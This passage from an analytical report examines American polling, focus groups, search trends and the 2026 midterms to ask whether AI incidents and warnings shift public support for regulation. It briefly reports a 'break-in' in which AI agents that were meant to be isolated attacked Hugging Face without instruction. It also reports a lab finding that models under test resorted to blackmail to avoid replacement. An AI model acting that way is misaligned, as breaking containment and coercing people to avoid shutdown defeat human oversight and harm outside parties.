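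News reports and pollsters mostly linked the results to these warnings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described the Politico poll as following warnings from industry figures. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* referred to a series of warnings the week it was published. Quinnipiac mentioned "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", a phrase that could cover both the warnings and the break-in.

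Landymore concluded from the Politico poll that the public mostly believes what AI leaders say. Only 26% of respondents thought the leaders were warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt. But people can believe a warning is sincere without being persuaded by it, and they may have feared AI already. Also, 74% of Americans polled by Quinnipiac University had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. This distrust may help explain why the three executives' warnings failed with conservatives in July, although Engagious didn't report asking about trust.

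Comparing polls from before and after July can't separate the effect of the break-in from the effects of the resignation and the calls for a slowdown. It also can't show what would have happened without these events, because concern about AI was already rising. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in its 2025 survey to 39% in its 2026 survey.

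A flat result also doesn't prove that the break-in persuaded nobody. The change in a national figure is roughly the share of people who heard the news multiplied by its effect on them. If a quarter of Americans had heard of the break-in and it changed the answers of 10% of them, the national figure would rise by only 2.5 points, which the Quinnipiac comparison can't rule out. The focus groups suggest that few people had heard of the break-in by mid-August, but the participants weren't a representative sample, and coverage continued afterward.

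The June survey from Pew Research Center (2026) provides a baseline from just before the break-in, but many other events will also have happened by Pew's next survey.

In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing harm. These answers don't suggest that the break-in made autonomous AI the public's main fear. Support for precautions was still very high, with 91% saying it was important for the country to establish guardrails and 86% in favor of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. On the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. In March, the same pollster had found 74% dissatisfied with the government's efforts to regulate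 AI, so support for rules was strong before the summer.

### Searches after the chatbot suicides

Search data supplement polls by giving some idea of whether people look into AI on their own. Trippenbach and colleagues report that search interest in "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news stories appeared about suicides linked to AI chatbots. They take this as support for their view that people respond to harms close to their own lives.

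The timing is suggestive, but as with the polls, other events could explain the rise in searches. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and many American students returned to school, where some would have had to write about AI policy. Tools such as Google Trends also show searches relative to a term's own peak, so a score near zero means only that there were few searches compared with the later spike. And people who look up "AI regulation" may support it, oppose it or just be curious.

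Still, searches measure salience, which the September polls mostly don't. Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others, and it can rise after an incident even if their opinions of AI stay the same.

### Do warning shots work?

The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026) that OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot". In debates about AI, the term usually means an incident serious enough to alert people to a larger danger while there is still time to prevent it. Some people who worry about AI expect such an event to persuade the public where arguments have failed.

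Before the break-in, Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs discussed a version of this idea with the editor of The Argument, an American magazine. They argued that opinion can change quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real, and Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI a salient issue. One of their examples was Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States. Overturning it was unpopular beforehand, but polls didn't reveal how much that would hurt Republicans in 2022 until it happened. They also pointed out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

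Neither example is conclusive. Voters already understood what the end of Roe would mean, because Americans had argued about abortion for decades. Manufacturing workers lost jobs to machines long before modern AI, so the exception for that industry may reflect an older worry.

The opposing argument is that an event persuades only people who are already prepared to interpret it. Someone who has heard that AI agents may pursue goals nobody gave them can see the break-in as an early example of that danger, while someone else may see one more hacking story, or a software fault that the company will repair. On this view, campaigners have to explain the danger before a disaster happens, because otherwise the public will draw some other lesson from it.

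The dial tests are evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Conservatives who had been unmoved by the executives' warnings, and who mostly knew nothing about the break-in, reportedly came to see catastrophe as plausible within a single session, without needing years of exposure to ideas about AI risk. Judging by the films they mentioned, science fiction may have prepared them somewhat, but most Americans have that preparation too.

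The tests fit a weaker version of the claim quite well. Participants first heard about jobs, children and privacy, and then heard an account of the break-in written to explain why it mattered. The break-in had happened weeks earlier and most participants hadn't noticed it, so the event alone had done little to change their opinions.

The August 2025 searches suggest that some incidents need much less explanation than the break-in. Anyone can understand a teenager's death, and parents can easily imagine it happening in their own family. To see why the break-in is alarming, people have to know that the agents were supposed to be isolated and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. People may draw a narrower lesson from the teenager's death, though. A suicide linked to a chatbot is a good reason to demand protections for children, but it doesn't obviously suggest that AI could escape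 human control.

### Showing people what AI can do

A capability demonstration shows people what an AI system can do, by letting them use it or by reporting a test of it. Unlike an incident, it does not require anything to go wrong. Using generative AI, which produces text or images, made people more positive about the technology and did not raise their sense of personal risk in a 2024 experiment with 1,041 British adults.

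This result is evidence against the idea that people will become alarmed simply by trying a powerful AI system. It makes sense because companies design these products to be helpful and pleasant, and a short session mostly shows people what they could gain. But the experiment doesn't rule out other effects, since people may think AI endangers society without feeling in danger themselves. The systems of 2024 were also far weaker than those of late 2026, which can do a skilled person's work for a day or more without help. People may react differently to watching an AI do their own job than to asking it for a poem.

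Ordinary use of AI has spread widely since then, but Americans as a whole haven't become more confident in it. In the Rutgers survey, 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day. Fewer than one in ten would let it make final decisions about hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. The share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives also rose as use grew. This is compatible with the British experiment, since use could make people somewhat more positive while news about jobs or children has a larger negative effect.

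Reports of laboratory tests are a more promising way to show people the dangers. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic reported that AI models in staged scenarios sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. No published experiment appears to have tested, against a control group, how findings like this or findings of AI deception affect public opinion. It is hard to guess how people would react. Such tests show an AI system doing something threatening, which an ordinary chatbot session doesn't, but skeptics can object that the researchers set up the situation to get that result. The break-in also began in a test, but it had a real victim outside the company, and participants in Engagious's groups responded to it as a real event.

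## Whether worry becomes support for regulation and votes

A message about AI could change whether people agree that governments should regulate AI, which rules they choose, and how much the issue affects their vote. Messages can do little to increase support for regulation because most Americans already favor it. This produces a ceiling effect, the difficulty of measuring an increase when nearly everyone already gives the highest answer.

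In June 2026, 78% of likely voters chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation. A message that persuaded a quarter of the remaining 22% would raise support by 5.5 points. An ordinary survey experiment with 500 people in each of two groups could easily miss that effect, because at that level of support the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about five points.

### What the AI Policy Institute found

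The 78% figure comes from a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which has a stake in the answer. According to its *New Polling* (2026), AIPI exists to educate policymakers and the public about the need for AI oversight because of the catastrophic risks of superintelligence. Its sister organization, the AI Policy Network, campaigns for legislation.

AIPI asked most of its policy questions as forced choices between stated alternatives rather than as single statements to agree or disagree with. This removes the temptation to agree with whatever the pollster says.

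| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards | Ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |

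The mandatory standards would make companies guard against their most advanced models helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. The temporary ban would stop companies from building anything more powerful than today's systems until research had proved it safe.

Support for the ban depended heavily on the alternative. Respondents preferred it to no regulation by a wide margin, but only 21% chose it when they could have standards instead. AIPI concludes that people were objecting to having no rules more than asking for a ban. Responses to its questions about local data centers support that reading, since 57% chose a ban over a data center with no AI-specific rules, but 38% chose a ban over one with safety rules and job protections.

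The same reasoning makes the support for standards look less impressive. Standards are the middle option, so people who lean toward a ban and people who lean toward freedom for companies can both accept them. AIPI says it paired each option with its strongest objection, but one of those objections, slower innovation, is harder to picture than a bioweapon.

AIPI also asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. AIPI concludes that support persists when the wording changes, but the questions also described different policies, from national-security testing to mandatory standards, so the range reflects people's views of each policy as well as the effect of wording. The two most comparable questions both asked about a formal review before release. Support was 68% when AIPI compared the review to the approval of new drugs and offered a "light touch" as the alternative,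 and 65% when it simply asked whether people supported the review, a difference well within the margin of error.

The highest figures come from three agree-or-disagree statements from AIPI. Some 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. Agreeing was easy, since AIPI didn't say how an off switch would work or what it would cost. People in Engagious's focus groups also backed a kill switch whether or not they feared catastrophe, so the 86% shouldn't be read as a measure of fear.

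Support was just as high earlier in the year. In January and February, 81% of voters in closely fought House districts and in states with competitive Senate races preferred regulation to none, according to the AI Policy Institute.

### What other pollsters found

Pollsters who don't campaign on AI also find majority support for regulation. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March for *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). In that survey, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much.

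But the two surveys differ on how divided the parties are. In AIPI's survey, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose standards over no regulation, and AIPI calls partisan differences "negligible". In Annenberg's, 77% of Democrats but only 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. This is probably because Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record, and many Republicans were reluctant to criticize their own party's administration. Campaigners who rely on AIPI's figures may overestimate how many Republicans would support a bill that President Trump opposed.

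In a May poll of 1,002 registered voters drawn at random from a voter file, Fox News (2026) found that 40% considered federal regulation of AI extremely urgent and another 37% very urgent. 80% said regulation should prioritize protecting the public, and 19% said promoting innovation. But slightly more people gave "a great deal" of responsibility for the issue to the technology industry (54%) than to the federal government (51%). Many people want both government-led and company-led standards, but AIPI's question made respondents choose one.

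The most recent of these polls, by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, came after the summer's break-in and September's warnings. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That is close to AIPI's figures on control, which came from questions about agreement rather than importance.

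Being worried about AI evidently doesn't always make people want the government to act. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. In the Fox News poll, however, people under 30 were less likely than those 65 and over to call regulation urgent (69% against 84%) and to put protecting the public ahead of innovation (66% against 88%). The polls were five months apart, but young adults were also the most afraid of extinction in YouGov's 2023 survey.

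### Which policies people choose

A message can still raise or lower support for particular policies, which have less support to begin with. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts or nothing. Two texts said AI could cut buildings' energy use and emissions, and the other two said AI's electricity demand could rival that of entire countries. One version of each message cited a scientist and the other cited a news article.

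Participants then rated their agreement, from −100 to 100, that AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation. The control group averaged 42. The negative texts raised this by 5.4 points, a statistically significant change. The positive texts lowered it by 4.2 points, which was not significant overall, although the one that cited a news article produced a significant fall of 6.0. Brodeur and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction. On a two-sided test, even the 5.4-point rise would narrowly miss significance.

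The texts changed people's beliefs much more. On a scale of the same length, the negative texts lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points and the positive ones raised it by 21. Support for regulation moved only about a fifth as far. The positive texts also raised support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points, probably because they were about energy use in buildings. A message seems to affect support for a policy most when it addresses that policy's exact purpose, so a general warning about AI may do little to raise support for a specific safety rule.

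Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied how people choose among regulations, without trying to persuade them. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied at random in purpose (safety or innovation), author (governments or technology firms) and level (national or international).

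People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They also preferred governments to firms and international to national rules, but these preferences were only about a quarter as strong. The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. In the other 57%, the gap must have been about 12 ÷ 0.57, or 21 points, so people chose safety roughly 60% of the time.

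That is much less one-sided than the 80% to 19% in the Fox News poll. One reason is that respondents were also weighing who would write the rules and whether they would be national or international. Another is that the average includes China and India, where the preference for safety was weakest. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. They also preferred rules written by governments, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. This matches the almost even split in the Fox News poll on whether to coordinate with other countries.

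Respondents chose between two regulations each time and could not reject both. But they also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and even proposals with the less popular features averaged above the midpoint.

Worry about AI and support for regulation tend to go together. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier supported regulation more and had a stronger preference for safety. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. But these are correlations. Distrust of technology companies, for instance, could make someone both worried about AI and keen to regulate it, in which case a frightening message wouldn't necessarily raise support.

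### Few voters put AI first

Support for regulation has little political effect if it doesn't influence how people vote. In The Argument's poll of May and June, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

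By subtraction, about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two priorities. So about a third of the people who prioritized AI thought extinction likely, compared with 27% of all voters. Rounding makes the estimate rough, but fear of extinction doesn't seem to be the main reason people prioritize AI.

One reason may be that the danger still seems theoretical, as Jain argues. Another may be that voters see little difference between the parties on AI, so even those who care a great deal about it have no reason to vote on it. In the AP-NORC poll, few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas, and "about the same" was most common for AI regulation, at 24%.

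### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, after a campaign in which AI data centers were a prominent issue. Polls differed widely on how much this mattered. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3% of voters called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports that AI came last in a post-election survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, with 1% saying it drove their vote. But Gage's *The AI factions* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor.

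These figures are compatible because a voter can name only one most important issue but can call any number of issues a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. American networks usually share their exit polls, so this may not be independent confirmation.

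There is no sign that AI became a top priority between the summer and the election. The Argument found that 6% named AI when people could pick two issues, and NBC found that 3% named data centers when they could pick one. Those rates are about the same after allowing for the number of picks, although the questions covered different topics. Reason objects that even 3% is a big change from 2024, when practically nobody would have named data centers. It also argues that anger about data centers added to the wider anger about prices, because people mainly fear higher electricity bills. That is plausible, but voters had many other reasons to be angry about prices.

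Local votes are stronger evidence because they record what people did. The side opposed to data center development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and Mills quotes Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily as seeing little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. But these contests took place where data centers were already controversial, and they don't show whether the issue also affects people's choice of senator.

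The results for candidates are harder to interpret. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost had records favorable to AI. But Republicans in Congress generally favored data centers, and they lost heavily for many reasons. The figure would be more informative if compared with the share of Republicans who had such records among those who kept similar seats. Gage reports that all 11 candidates targeted by two groups critical of the AI industry lost, but such groups can pick opponents who are already likely to lose. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, and suggests that Republicans had adopted the same position, leaving these Democrats little to gain. Candidates in difficult races may also have been the most willing to campaign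 on the issue.

Analysts disagreed about how much AI influenced the election. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, describe a similar conclusion as uncontroversial. The polls fit Hashim's view better.

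Voters acted on data centers, and none of this suggests that they voted on catastrophic risk. Many did have concerns about superintelligent AI. In a September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Before the election, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) suggested that such fears could sway the result.

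Low salience doesn't rule out legislation. Hashim expects a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models to pass early in 2027, because Democratic leaders treat AI as a priority whether or not it won them votes. The bill would still need Trump's signature.

### Everyday harms as a way to raise salience

The data center votes support the argument that campaigns should start with harms people can see. Trippenbach and colleagues make the same argument about jobs and children. Concerns about electricity bills, water use and a building on the edge of town have produced results at the ballot box, which warnings of extinction have never done.

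A local ban on data centers doesn't require anyone to test an AI system. Mills reports that Persily thinks existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but not with existential risk. In the same discussion, Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, said he understood "the idea of starting with kids" but feared there wasn't time to regulate one issue after another. He wants a federal agency that can evaluate AI systems before companies release them.

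Electoral pressure could make the problem worse. Irwin, Hashim and Ford argue in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026) that new AI policies will have to affect how voters feel in their daily lives if Democrats are to keep their support. A policy that lowered bills would do that, but a rule that prevented a catastrophe probably wouldn't, because nobody would notice that it had worked.

Such policies could still reduce catastrophic risk. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data center capacity. Less computing power could slow the development of dangerous systems and give safety researchers more time, unless companies built data centers elsewhere.

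Campaigns could also attach safety rules to a popular cause. Voters preferred AIPI's package, which combined a regulated data center with worker retraining and protections against extreme risks, to a ban by 47% to 38%. AIPI didn't test the parts separately, so the retraining may explain most of the package's support. Lawmakers could therefore keep the parts that voters notice and drop the rest, with little risk at the next election because so few voters rank AI among their top issues.
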